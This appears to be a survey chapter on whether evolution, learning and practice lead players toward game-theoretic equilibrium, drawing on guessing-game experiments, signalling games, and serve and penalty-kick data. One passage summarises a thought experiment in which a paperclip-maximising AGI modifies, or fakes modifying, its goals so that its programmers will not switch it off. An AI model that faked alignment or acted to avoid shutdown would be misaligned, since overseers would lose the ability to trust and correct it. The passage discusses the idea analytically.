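Each higher level of skill has a cost and a chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. The effective cost of deception is the smallest ratio of that cost to that chance among the higher levels.

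In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose cheating a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. A more skilled player fools ordinary cooperators half the time, but her skill reduces her payoff by 0.5 a game. The effective cost of deception, meaning the cost per successful deception, is therefore 1. If she cooperates whenever she can't deceive, she averages 4 before the cost and 3.5 after it. Honest cooperators earn 3, so deceivers spread. If she succeeds only one time in five, the effective cost is 2.5, which is more than the gain of 2. She then averages 2.9, and deceivers die out.

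When deception takes little effort, this game has no stable state, not even one in which everyone defects. Players with the same level of skill still recognise each other's preferences, so a group of them could always start cooperating among themselves. This result depends on Heller and Mohlin's assumption that equals cannot deceive each other, but equals may be the people we find hardest to read.

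One way to defeat mimics is to use a signal that is itself the commitment. Ao and Wu imagine an AI agent that acts for its user, can't defect and is visible to the other side. A selfish person can adopt it only by giving up the chance to defect. But because the agent can't defect, people who haven't adopted it can exploit its users. With the payoffs above, a conditional cooperator gains from using the agent only if conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population. Suppose they start at 40 per cent. Without the agent, everyone would defect and their share wouldn't change. With it, some of them cooperate, selfish players profit from this, and the share of conditional cooperators falls to about a sixth, at which point nobody uses the agent any more. Ao and Wu find that this decline can be avoided if people can refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't made the same commitment.

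### Learners who aren't purely selfish

Selection can act on how players learn, as well as on what they want in a single encounter. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of players who play many rounds and decide whether to cooperate based on what both did in the last round. From time to time, each player considers a slight change to its strategy. A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises its own payoff. The alternative learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff when both players are doing about equally well, and to reduce the difference between them when they are not.

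In one game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Two selfish learners who started with random strategies ended up cooperating in only about 6 per cent of runs and defecting in most. When just one of the two was the alternative kind of learner, most pairs ended up cooperating.

The alternative learner changes which behaviour earns the selfish learner the most. Suppose both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the alternative learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. But it can cooperate more often after the selfish learner has cooperated, and eventually the selfish learner earns more by cooperating too.

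McAvoy and colleagues then let players replace their learning rules with more successful ones. Selfish learning did better if players changed learning rules about as often as strategies. If they changed learning rules much more slowly, other rules spread among selfish learners in many classic games. One likely reason is that the alternative learner's early cooperation immediately lowers its own payoff, while the benefit comes only after its partner has adapted. The alternative learner's success is also limited in the stag hunt, where even two alternative learners can get stuck hunting hares because neither can raise their total payoff alone.

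Learning badly can be an advantage too. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) models players who differ in how sensitive they are to payoffs. A sensitive learner nearly always switches to an action with a higher payoff, while a noisy learner switches partly at random. One of the paper's games is the snowdrift game, in which two people need a road cleared and each would rather the other did it. The table gives your payoff.

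| | Other works | Other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| You work | 1 | 0.1 |
| You shirk | 1.5 | 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in each of them one player works and the other shirks. Suppose the noisy learner is the one working. It would lose only 0.1 by stopping, so it stops about 45 per cent of the times it reconsiders. Neither player is then working, and the sensitive learner soon starts, because working would bring it 0.1 instead of nothing. The noisy learner now has the better role, shirking while the other works. It leaves this role less often, because it would lose 0.5 by going back to work, and the sensitive learner seldom stops working. With the sensitivities in Couto and colleagues' example, the noisy learner averages about 0.74 and the sensitive one 0.63.

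If sensitivity can evolve, it therefore stops rising at some point in this game, even though sensitivity itself carries no penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma it rises without limit, because the more sensitive learner defects more often and earns more. Noisy play helps a player only when it makes the other player give way.

### Ignoring other people's commitments

The firm gains by insisting on an output of 6 because its rival responds by producing less. If the rival always produced 4, the firm would have no reason to insist. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore added players with fixed actions to a model of evolving preferences, in a class of games that includes our duopoly.

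In the original model, each firm cares about its own profit plus some multiple of its rival's, and the multiple can be negative. In the duopoly, the only stable multiple is minus one third, which is a form of spite. Against an ordinary profit maximiser, the spiteful firm makes 4.8 units and earns 17.28, while its rival makes 3.6 and earns 12.96. But against a firm that always makes 4 units, the spiteful firm earns only 15.56, less than the 16 it would have earned without spite.

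DiGiovanni and colleagues found that spiteful preferences are no longer the only ones that can last when players can also use fixed actions. If working out a best response is penalised even slightly more than repeating a fixed action, the winning strategy in any single game is to always play the Nash equilibrium. The extra penalty also blocks the secret handshake, because a player who treats its own kind differently needs a more complicated strategy.

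The result changed when players faced two different games and incurred a penalty for each separate action they had to remember. If the penalty was high enough, simulated populations settled on one set of preferences, altruistic or spiteful, and applied it to both games. It had to be about 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out best responses. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that this may look unrealistic, but argue that the penalty for learning habits recurs with every new situation, while the penalty for being able to reason is incurred only once. Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players had a similar advantage over players who relied on habit when situations were new.

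### Is commitment just good game theory?

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, consider agents that could choose their own preferences. Their main example is an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, whose only goal is to make paperclips. If its programmers might switch it off and can at least partly see its goals, it may make more paperclips by changing itself to care about their welfare too. A promise alone wouldn't convince them, because the system would have no reason to keep it once it was safe. Faking the change would serve the original goal even better, so others would look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as code they can read. Miller and colleagues argue that where many such systems compete and falling slightly behind is fatal, the survivors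 might give up almost all of their original goals for ones that win allies and deter enemies. These are thought experiments, and they don't apply to a system powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

A defender of game theory can reply that a player who adopts a useful commitment is following the theory, provided we describe a larger game that includes the choice of commitment. Suppose the owners of our two firms first choose how to pay their managers, and the managers then choose how much to make. In equilibrium, each owner ties the manager's bonus to profit plus 2.4 for every unit sold, and each manager makes 4.8 units. The owners are maximising profit, and game theory predicts both the bonuses and the output.

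This is correct as a defence of the analysis, since all the models in this section compare the payoffs of different types to find which do best. But the claim that competition produces payoff maximisers is a prediction about the individuals who make the decisions, and neither manager maximises profit. An economist who assumed that they did would predict a price of 4, when the actual price is 2.4. In the evolutionary version, there may be no owner who chose the bias. The head of each firm is overconfident, and firms with less confident heads have shrunk.

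A player also can't always get the benefit of a commitment while keeping its old preferences. Miller and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for a system to behave as if its goal had changed, because others respond to the goal itself, so only a real change, or a successful fake, will win their trust. In the duopoly, a firm that still cares only about profit will cut output from 6 to 4.5 once its rival has settled on 3, and a rival that can see this will make 4 instead. An economist predicting output in such a market has to know how much the firms can see of each other's motives, which Alchian's and Friedman's arguments leave out.

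## Do people become more strategic with practice in experiments?

In a laboratory, economists can set the payoffs, explain them to every player and pay in cash. If the players are anonymous strangers, they have little chance to reveal their motives or commit to a choice in advance. These conditions help economists see whether people come closer to equilibrium with practice, though it is harder to tell whether they understand the game better or have only adjusted to the results.

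### First attempts

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game in a classroom for four rounds. In four of the sessions, with 67 players in all, the target was two thirds of the average guess. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13, and the others got nothing.

The average first guess was about 37, and nobody guessed 0. The best guess would have been about 25. Roughly a quarter of the players guessed between 20 and 25, close to the level-2 guess of 22, and no more than one in ten reasoned further than that. The average first guess was lower, at 27, in three other sessions where the target was half the average, so people weren't picking numbers at random.

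A single guess doesn't show how someone reasoned, though. A player may guess 22 because she expects everyone else to be at level 1, or because she has ruled out guesses above 67, which can never be the target, and assumes that the others will choose at random from the rest. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) separated such explanations by having 88 students play 16 different games, each with a new partner. The students saw no results until the end and earned about $41 on average.

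In these games, each player has a range of allowed guesses and earns more the closer her guess is to a given multiple of her partner's. Suppose you may guess from 300 to 500 and aim for 0.7 times your partner's guess. Your partner may guess from 100 to 900 and aims for 1.5 times yours. At level 1 you expect your partner to guess at random, averaging 500, so you guess 350. At level 2 you expect a level-1 partner, who guesses 600, so you guess 420. In equilibrium you guess 500 and your partner guesses 750. If your partner's multiple were 1.3, the equilibrium guesses would fall to 300 and 390, but your level-1 guess would still be 350.

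Over 16 games, each way of reasoning produces a distinctive series of guesses. Of the 88 students, 43 matched one of these series exactly in at least seven games. Twenty of them were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, while eight played the equilibrium. After further statistical tests on all the students, Costa-Gomes and Crawford put 27 at level 1, 17 at level 2 and 11 at equilibrium, and left 30 unclassified. Only one student seemed to choose the best response to what the others actually did.

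Students could find the equilibrium once they were taught how. Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained a separate group of students to work it out and paid them to play against a computer that followed it, and a large majority succeeded. The untrained students therefore missed it either because they expected their partners to play something else or because nobody had shown them how to look for it.

### What changes with repetition

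In Nagel's four sessions of the two-thirds guessing game, the average guess fell from 37 to 24, then 16, then 9. A simple rule would have produced nearly the same fall without any progress in reasoning. If everyone had just guessed two thirds of the previous average, the averages would have been 37, 24, 16 and 11.

Nagel therefore measured each guess against the previous round's average. One step of reasoning means guessing about two thirds of that average, and two steps means about four ninths.

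| Guess compared with the previous average | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above it | 13% | 6% |
| About the same | 15% | 3% |
| One step below | 21% | 10% |
| Two steps below | 31% | 48% |
| Three or more steps below | 19% | 33% |

Two steps of reasoning remained the most common choice, and Nagel concluded that the players' reasoning had not become deeper. But the share who reasoned at least two steps rose from 51 to 81 per cent.

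Nagel's explanation of how players adjusted can account for this without assuming that they reasoned more deeply. Suppose the last average was 36 and you guessed 27, or three quarters of it. The new average turns out to be 24, so the target was 16, only 44 per cent of 36. Your guess was too high, so next time you guess a smaller fraction of the latest average. Among players who hadn't just won, about 73 per cent of changes went in the direction this rule predicts. A player can follow the rule by noticing whether her guess was above or below the target, without considering what anyone else is thinking.

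People learned an equilibrium strategy faster when the best response stayed the same from round to round. In three more sessions, the target was four thirds of the average guess, and the best guess was always 100 from the second round onwards. The share of players who guessed 100 rose from 16 per cent in the second round to 68 per cent in the fourth.

Some people learn faster than others. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a test of visual puzzles, then had them play a guessing game for ten rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, the guess closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won $6. In the first round, students who scored in the top half on the test guessed 42.9 on average and those in the bottom half guessed 43.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

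The gap between high and low scorers emerged with practice. By the tenth round, the average guess was 4.3 in groups of high scorers and 8.2 in groups of low scorers. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 about 29 per cent of the time in groups of high scorers and 13 per cent of the time in groups of low scorers. Even the groups of high scorers were therefore usually not at equilibrium.

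In mixed groups, high and low scorers made similar guesses on average, but high scorers earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds. The average player earned $20. Gill and Prowse estimate that high scorers reasoned at higher levels when their opponents were also high scorers, while low scorers didn't adjust to their opponents. They also cite a 2012 experiment by Agranov and others, in which undergraduates reasoned further when they faced graduates with some experience of the game. A person's level therefore depends partly on her judgement of the other players, and is not a fixed limit on how far she can think.

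Gill and Prowse's simulations suggest that most students would still have earned more by reasoning further. In mixed groups, high scorers earned about $4.60 less over the ten rounds than they would have at the most profitable level of reasoning, and low scorers earned about $7.75 less. Among the 270 students who also took personality tests, the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones learned faster, though intelligence had a larger effect.

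### Experienced players among beginners

The players in these experiments gained experience together, whereas in most markets newcomers keep arriving. In *Competing Against Experienced and Inexperienced Players*, Slonim (2005) brought newcomers into games similar to Nagel's and found that the newcomers played the same way whether or not their opponents had experience. Experienced players soon learned to take the newcomers into account, and guesses stopped moving towards equilibrium whenever new players came in.

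*Does experience always pay?* (Slonim and Leider, 2006) reports that experienced players won 58 per cent of Slonim's games, against 20 per cent for less experienced players. There were only ten experienced players, eight of whom earned more than their opponents. Still, the result shows how a market could stay away from equilibrium even if everyone in it learned well, as long as beginners kept arriving and experts made money by predicting their choices.

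Only one player can win a guessing game, so experienced players can gain only if others lose. Slonim and Leider ran a similar test with nearly 400 people in four games where players could also gain together. Experienced players earned between 3 per cent less and 6 per cent more than newcomers, depending on the game, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Of 78 experienced players, 36 earned more than their newcomer partners and 31 earned less. The experiment could have missed an earnings advantage of up to about a quarter, but it would have detected one as large as that in Slonim's guessing games.

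In one of the four games, three players each have 100 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each player then receives points equal to two thirds of the pot's total. Each point contributed returns only two thirds of a point to its contributor, so contributing nothing is best for each player whatever the others do. But everyone ends up with 200 points if all contribute everything, compared with 100 if nobody contributes.

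In groups that gained experience together, contributions averaged about 50 in the first round and less than 10 in the last, so average earnings fell from about 150 points to below 110. But when experienced players joined a new group, their first contribution was about 14 points higher than it had been in their first group. Slonim and Leider suggest that these players may have been trying to signal cooperation to the newcomers. If so, they had learned something from practice about how groups behave, and it led them away from the equilibrium of a single round.

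### Does the learning carry over to a new game?

Players who understand a game should be able to adapt when it changes, unlike players who have only learned a habit. Cooper and Kagel tested this in *Learning and Transfer in Signaling Games* (2004), using a game between an established firm and a possible entrant. The established firm has either high or low costs, with equal probability, and chooses an output level from 1 to 7. The entrant sees the output but not the costs, and wants to enter only if the costs are high. Without the threat of entry, a high-cost firm would do best at level 2 and a low-cost firm at level 4.

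In the first version of the game, an entrant who can't tell the two types apart does better by staying out. High-cost firms can therefore keep entrants away by producing at level 4, as if they had low costs. The students gradually learned to do this. Cooper and Kagel then changed the entrant's payoffs so that it was better to enter when in doubt. Now a low-cost firm has to prove that its costs are low, which it can do by producing at level 6, because that would never be worthwhile for a high-cost firm.

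In the first 12 rounds after the change, students playing low-cost firms chose an output above level 4 about 26 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent just before it. Beginners who started with the second version did so only 8.5 per cent of the time in their first 12 rounds. Nothing that had worked for low-cost firms before the change gave the experienced students a reason to choose such high outputs, and players who expected entrants to behave as before would have seen no need to. Cooper and Kagel estimate that 19 per cent of players in the first session tried to work out how entrants would respond to their own payoffs, compared with 32 per cent of those who came back for another session. These estimates come from a model fitted to the data, and only three sessions, of 12 to 16 students each, included the change.

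Players had more trouble with a much smaller change. In another experiment, with 131 students, Cooper and Kagel kept the game the same but asked some players to choose a price instead of an output, rescaled the payoffs, and flipped the payoff tables. Among those playing low-cost firms, the share of strategic choices had been rising by almost 5 percentage points each time they took that role. It fell by 3 points the first time they played it after the switch. It later rose again, but never caught up with the share among players who hadn't been switched.

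It is also uncertain whether individuals can apply what they learn to a changed game. In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (Cooper and Kagel, 2004), individuals who had practised the first version played less strategically than beginners after the entrant's payoffs changed, but experienced two-person teams played more strategically than inexperienced teams. The teams' recorded discussions suggest that putting themselves in the entrant's place was an important step towards playing strategically. Experienced teams did this much more often just after the change than beginner teams playing the same game.

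A team has an advantage simply because either member may find the answer. If 30 per cent of individuals would find it alone, then 51 per cent of random pairs contain at least one person who would. Teams matched or exceeded the rate calculated this way in two of the three versions that Cooper and Kagel studied, so discussion probably helped teammates see things neither would have seen alone.

How experimenters describe a game also affects learning. *The Role of Context and Team Play in Cross-Game Learning*, a later article by Cooper and Kagel, found that when a superficial change in the game came with a new description in business terms, individuals' learning stalled relative to that of players who kept the same abstract labels throughout. The new description didn't disrupt teams.

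Seeing results can make it harder for people to understand a game. Rick and Weber's *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback* (2010) reports three experiments in which people who played without seeing results could learn to delete dominated strategies step by step, and then used the method in new games with a similar structure. People who had seen results while they practised typically didn't carry the method over. Asking players to explain their choices had much the same effect as withholding results, which suggests that both made people think harder about the game.

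People don't always become more strategic when results are withheld, though. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's students saw no results either, but they played one game no differently when it came twelfth than when it came third. Only two of the 88 seemed to move up from level 1 to level 2. One possible reason is that almost every game was different from the last.

Rick and Weber's finding casts doubt on the idea that competition produces strategic understanding. A shopkeeper sees her takings every day and seldom has to explain her prices to anyone. Under these conditions she can readily learn which price works, but she is less likely to learn what to do when the market changes.

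### The cost of playing equilibrium too soon

When the target in Nagel's experiment was half or two thirds of the average, the equilibrium guess of 0 was never the best one, even in the fourth round.

How much money players lose by playing the equilibrium depends on details that may not affect the equilibrium. Slonim and Leider also used a version of the traveller's dilemma that Monica Capra and others published in 1999. Each player claims between 80 cents and $2. The lower claimant receives a 50-cent reward and the higher claimant a 50-cent penalty, and in equilibrium both claim 80 cents. The average first claim was $1.34 in the original experiment and $1.43 in Slonim and Leider's, and claims in both experiments then moved towards 80 cents.

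Suppose your partner is equally likely to make any claim in the range. Here is what you would earn on average, in cents, with that penalty and with a much smaller one:

| Penalty and reward | Best claim | Best claim earns | Equilibrium claim of 80 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 132 | 130 |
| 5 | 190 | 135 | 85 |

With the large penalty, the equilibrium claim costs you only 2 cents, and even a player who knows no game theory has good reason to claim less than most people do. With the small penalty, the same claim costs you more than a third of what you could have earned. Players would also learn more slowly with the small penalty. If everyone claims 190, undercutting them by a cent gains you only 4 cents, whereas with the large penalty it always gains 49.

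A player who follows equilibrium does even worse in the centipede game. Nagel notes that in Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 1992 experiment, play started far from equilibrium and stayed far from it. In the earlier version where the pot doubles at every move, Ann gets 0.40 by stopping at once, 0.20 if she passes and Bob stops, and 1.60 if he passes too and she then stops. Passing is therefore better unless she thinks Bob is more than 86 per cent likely to stop. If only one Bob in ten stops, passing earns her 1.46 on average, more than three times her equilibrium payoff.

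Ann can't work out that chance from the payoffs, and perhaps not from Bob's skill at thinking ahead either. According to Gill and Prowse, 69 per cent of first movers stopped at once in an experiment with tournament chess players, but only 4 per cent did in a close replication.

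## Do professionals and firms play as game theory predicts?

The centipede game was new to the tournament chess players. We learn more about how practice affects strategy by watching people play the games they play for a living. Professional sport offers many such games, with high stakes and a public record of every move. Most are also zero-sum, so a player who uses the equilibrium mix gets at least the equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent, without having to guess how well that opponent reasons.

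### Two tests of mixed play

A tennis player who is about to serve must choose whether to aim to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver has to lean one way before seeing the ball. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), illustrate the choice with these chances that the server wins the point:

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve goes left | 58% | 79% |
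| Serve goes right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, and the server wins 65 per cent of points whether serving left or right. If the receiver leaned each way equally often, serves to the left would win 68.5 per cent of points and serves to the right only 61 per cent, so the server should serve left more often.

In a real match nobody can observe these four chances, or which way the receiver meant to lean. But anyone can see where each serve went and who won the point, which is enough for two tests:

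- **Equal success rates.** The server should win equally often on both sides. This is mainly a test of the receiver, whose mix is what makes the two rates equal.
- **No pattern over time.** The direction of a serve shouldn't depend on the directions of earlier ones, because a receiver could exploit the pattern. This is a test of the server.

People in laboratories usually fail both tests. In an experiment that Barry O'Neill published in 1987, 50 people each played a simple card game 105 times, at five cents a hand. In equilibrium, each card wins equally often. When Walker and Wooders analysed the results, 10 of the 50 players had success rates that differed so much between cards that chance would produce such a gap only one time in twenty. If everyone had faced an equilibrium opponent, two or three players would have had a gap that large.

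### Tennis serves

Walker and Wooders collected 3,026 first serves from ten matches between leading male tennis players, most of them finals of major tournaments. They treated each match as four games in the game-theoretic sense, one for each combination of server and side of the court. The server's success rates when aiming left and right differed by enough to cross the same threshold in only one of the 40 games, when chance alone would produce two. Overall, servers won 64 per cent of points when they aimed left and 65 per cent when they aimed right. But they failed the other test because they switched between left and right too often, as people generally do when they try to be random.

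But the sample was small. If every receiver had made the error in the example above, leaning each way equally often, the test on all 40 games together would have missed it 42 per cent of the time. Walker and Wooders also chose long matches, which may have been long because both players were playing well.

*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used a far larger sample of 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches, recorded by a ball-tracking system between 2005 and 2009.

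| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Points won on first serves from the right-hand side of the court | 65.0% left, 64.7% right | 57.9% left, 56.6% right |
| Are success rates equal within matches? | Yes, whatever the receiver's rank | Yes against higher-ranked receivers, no against lower-ranked ones |
| Chance of serving right again after a serve to the right, if the player uses both sides equally | 42% | 34% |
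| Do higher-ranked servers show less of a pattern? | Yes | No |

Gauriot and colleagues' test has a random element, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal success rates in one run for men's first serves and in 45 per cent of runs for women's. It rejected them in every run for O'Neill's card players, although they had made only 5,250 decisions. Gauriot and colleagues also applied the test to an earlier collection of matches, where it rejected equal success rates in 49 per cent of runs for juniors, 18 per cent for women and none for men.

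Skill also affects how randomly players serve. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that a man ranked first in the world who uses both sides equally will follow a serve to the right with another about 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent that random serving would produce. For a man ranked 100th, the figure is about 38 per cent.

### Could the best players still do better?

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied many of the same players and rejected the hypothesis that they were playing an equilibrium. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body, and allowed a player's chance of winning a point to depend on the score and on the last two serves. They also examined the chance of winning a service game, the series of points in which one player serves, because small advantages add up over a game. A player who wins 55 per cent of points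 wins about 62 per cent of games.

In tests of 99 combinations of tennis server, receiver and court surface, the server could always have done better against the receiver's existing play. The best plan would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 per cent to an estimated 91.5 per cent. If all points were alike, he would have won about 71 per cent of them instead of 59 per cent.

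It would be surprising if Nadal had overlooked so large a gain, and he probably couldn't have kept it. The estimate assumes that Djokovic keeps receiving as before, but the plan specifies exactly where to serve in each situation. Under Djokovic's own best plan, for example, first serves generally go to Nadal's backhand, and Nadal would soon be waiting there. Anderson and colleagues accept that the gains might disappear quickly and that only a trial on court could settle it. But they also found plans with some randomness that would be harder for a receiver to detect and still beat what the players were doing. In a strict equilibrium, even a brief change of plan gains nothing, so if the estimates are right, the players were not quite in equilibrium.

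Anderson and colleagues trace most of the error to mistaken beliefs. Servers chose almost optimally given what they seemed to believe about their chances, but those beliefs were wrong. The possible gains averaged 15 per cent in matches between the most elite players and 26 per cent across all 99 combinations. Part of this difference arises because players who already win most service games have less room to improve.

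If a serve is easier to repeat soon after hitting it, or easier to return soon after facing it, a server playing the equilibrium strategy will take earlier serves into account. So switching serves too often is weaker evidence against equilibrium play than it first appears.

The two studies disagree about how good the best players are, but both find that stronger players leave less for an opponent to exploit.

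### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is a simpler contest. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper must choose a direction before seeing where it is going. The outcome is a goal or no goal, with no rally afterwards.

Individual penalty takers are difficult to test because most take few penalties and seldom face the same goalkeeper twice. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues, looking for predictions that still hold when data from many players are combined. One is that kickers should aim at the middle more often than goalkeepers stay there, and they did. Of the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, five had success rates that differed between directions by an amount that chance would produce only one time in ten. Gauriot and colleagues, who summarise the results, note that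 2.7 such kickers would be expected by chance.

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, collected 1,417 penalty kicks, most of them from Spain, Italy and England. Kickers scored 80 per cent of the time. They aimed at the middle with 7.5 per cent of their kicks, while goalkeepers stayed there for only 1.7 per cent. Kicks to the goalkeeper's left went in about 76 per cent of the time and kicks to the right about 82 per cent. This gap doesn't refute equilibrium, because each kicker could do equally well on both sides while better kickers aim right more often.

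It is fairer to test one player at a time. According to Gauriot and colleagues, 22 of the kickers had taken at least 30 penalties, and only two of them had success rates that differed significantly at the 5% level. Palacios-Huerta also found no pattern over time in players' choices, whereas the choices of tennis players and most laboratory subjects had shown one.

However, a test on so few kicks can detect only large errors. If a player takes 15 kicks to each side and scores about 80 per cent of them, the two scoring rates have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points before we can rule out luck with the usual confidence. The calculation also ignores differences between goalkeepers. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) dealt with this by having junior players take penalties against the same opponents repeatedly. The results were broadly consistent with the theory.

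### Does the skill transfer?

If footballers have learned to be unpredictable, they should be unpredictable in other games too. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professionals play a two-choice game with the same structure as a penalty kick in a laboratory, and reported that they played very close to equilibrium. The professionals also played O'Neill's card game, in which a player should use one card 40 per cent of the time and the other three 20 per cent each. As a group, they used the four cards 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 per cent of the time.

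Levitt, List and Reiley (*What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, 2009) ran similar experiments with students, bridge professionals, poker players and professional footballers from three American teams. The poker players came from the World Series of Poker and had earned an average of about $120,000 from poker in the previous year. They should have had an advantage, because poker depends on random play, which is almost useless in bridge.

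They didn't. In a two-choice card game called Hide and Seek, each player should show a red card 67 per cent of the time. Students did so 61 per cent of the time and poker players 56 per cent. Individual players were often much further off:

| Players and game | Share who missed the equilibrium mix by more than about 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij's professionals, penalty game | None |
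| Palacios-Huerta and Volij's professionals, O'Neill's game | 5% |
| Poker players, Hide and Seek | 57% as hider, 75% as seeker |
| American footballers, O'Neill's game | 63% in one role, 25% in the other |

Good players might depart from equilibrium on purpose if they expect their opponents to play badly. Levitt and colleagues therefore had some of the poker players play against a computer that began with the equilibrium mix and then exploited any departure from it. The players knew this, but their choices were still inconsistent with equilibrium.

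Thirteen other poker players could exploit a weak opponent, but not reliably. In O'Neill's game, they faced a computer that mistakenly chose each card equally often. Twelve of them came out ahead, and the group won 57.5 per cent of the money, when the best response would have won 62.5 per cent. In Hide and Seek, they won only 50.9 per cent against a computer making the same kind of mistake.

The footballers may not have noticed that the game resembled a penalty kick. When the researchers asked 12 of them whether it reminded them of any other game, none mentioned penalties. Of the 20 asked directly about penalties, only five clearly saw a resemblance. Many of the players also had little relevant experience, since few professional footballers ever take a penalty in a match. When asked about their own penalties, 44 per cent said they always did the same thing, such as kicking to the left.

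The two experiments differed in several ways. The Americans played 75 rounds in each of two roles, rather than 200 rounds in one role. They played against teammates in their own locker rooms. Often neither player in a pair was a goalkeeper, and there was no screen to hide their cards. Levitt and colleagues don't know whether any of this explains the gap.

But the original result is also open to doubt. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data and found the professionals' play inconsistent with equilibrium in several ways. Their mixes shifted during the experiment, and players who used an action often early on tended to use it less later. If a player chooses the first card 48 times in the first 100 rounds and 32 times in the next 100, the total is exactly the required 40 per cent. But if the player is correcting a running tally, an opponent who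 noticed the early surplus could predict fewer of those cards in the second half. Levitt and colleagues also point out that, even if every player had followed the equilibrium mix, totals as close to it as the professionals' would occur only about one time in ten.

The evidence therefore suggests that this skill doesn't carry over to games other than the one in which people learned it. Poker is the clearest example. A study by Joseph Hirschberg and others, cited by Levitt and colleagues, examined thousands of decisions in online poker and found that players equalised their payoffs across the actions they mixed. But professional poker players failed at a much simpler game in a hotel suite.

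The two centipede experiments with tournament chess players led to a similar dispute because their results differed so much. According to Gauriot and colleagues, Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff concluded in 2011 that expert chess players behave in this game much as students do. This is weaker evidence about skill than the card games provide, since a chess player may follow the backward induction perfectly and still pass because she doubts that her partner will act on it.

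### Learning, hiring and exit

Better tennis players play closer to equilibrium, perhaps because players learn as they rise, or because those who never learn drop out. Suppose half of all newcomers have an exploitable habit when receiving serve, and nobody ever changes. If 30 per cent of these players leave the tour each year and only 10 per cent of the others do, the share of remaining players from that intake with the habit falls from 50 to 22 per cent in five years. A survey of rankings would look the same if players had improved. We would have to follow the same players from year to year to tell the two explanations apart.

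Gauriot and colleagues suspect that selection explains why even lower-ranked men pass the test for receivers while lower-ranked women fail it. Men serve faster, and about 8.7 per cent of their first serves are aces, serves the receiver can't touch, compared with 4.4 per cent for women. A man who leans the wrong way too often may lose too many points to stay among the leading players, while a woman with the same weakness can make up for it in the rallies. This is a conjecture, and they accept that men may also have a stronger incentive to learn.

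Learning from results alone is hard. Against the receiver who leans each way equally often, serves to the left win 68.5 per cent of points and serves to the right win 61 per cent, but a server would need about 650 serves to be reasonably sure that the gap wasn't luck. Walker and Wooders had an average of 76 serves per match for each server and side of the court, so this would take eight or nine matches against the same opponent. A server who did discover the habit could raise his chance of winning a service game from about 83 to 88 per cent by always serving left, until the receiver adapted.

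One way for professionals to play more strategically is to buy advice. Anderson and colleagues argue that the growing business of sports analytics would make little sense if most professionals already played best responses. They expect its advice may eventually bring play closer to equilibrium. A player can follow such advice without understanding why it works, so the result could be as-if play in which only the analyst understands the strategy.

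Professional clubs are firms, and they too can hire analysts. Michael Lewis's 2003 book *Moneyball* described how statistical analysis improved the results of whole baseball teams. A club gains from such a hire even if none of its players has learned anything. Once rivals see that the method works, they can copy it or hire similar analysts, so the league may improve without any club going out of business.

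Even so, clubs with a great deal of money at stake have made systematic mistakes. Anderson and colleagues cite 2022 work by Vivek Bhattacharya and Greg Howard, who found that baseball pitchers mix their pitches but that some types of pitch are significantly more successful than others. They also cite David Romer's 2006 finding that American football teams made poor decisions on fourth down, a team's last attempt to gain the required distance before it must give up the ball. A coach can try for the distance or kick. Suppose that, compared with kicking, a successful attempt gains 2 points on average and a failed one loses 1.5. The team should then try for the distance whenever its chance of success is above 43 per cent. But each decision ends in a single success or failure, and the right choice will often fail.

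Most companies have even less to learn from than athletes do. If a firm changed its prices once a quarter, and its results were as noisy as points in tennis, 650 trials would take more than 160 years. A company that makes thousands of similar sales a day could run that many in less than a day. We should therefore expect firms to learn good strategy most easily in decisions that they repeat often and that have quick, clear results. They are much less likely to learn when to enter a new market or how a particular rival will respond to a merger.

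Firms that fail to learn good strategy won't necessarily go out of business, because survival depends on a firm's whole performance. Economists who expected selection to favour profit maximisers had total profit in mind, and strategy is only one part of that. Suppose a company has costs of 80 for every 100 of sales, while its rivals have costs of 90. If bad bidding loses it 5 of every 100, it still makes 15, while a rival with perfect strategy makes 10. The company can stay near the top for years without correcting the mistake, like a tennis player who returns serve badly but wins the rallies.

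## Do artificial agents converge on equilibrium play?

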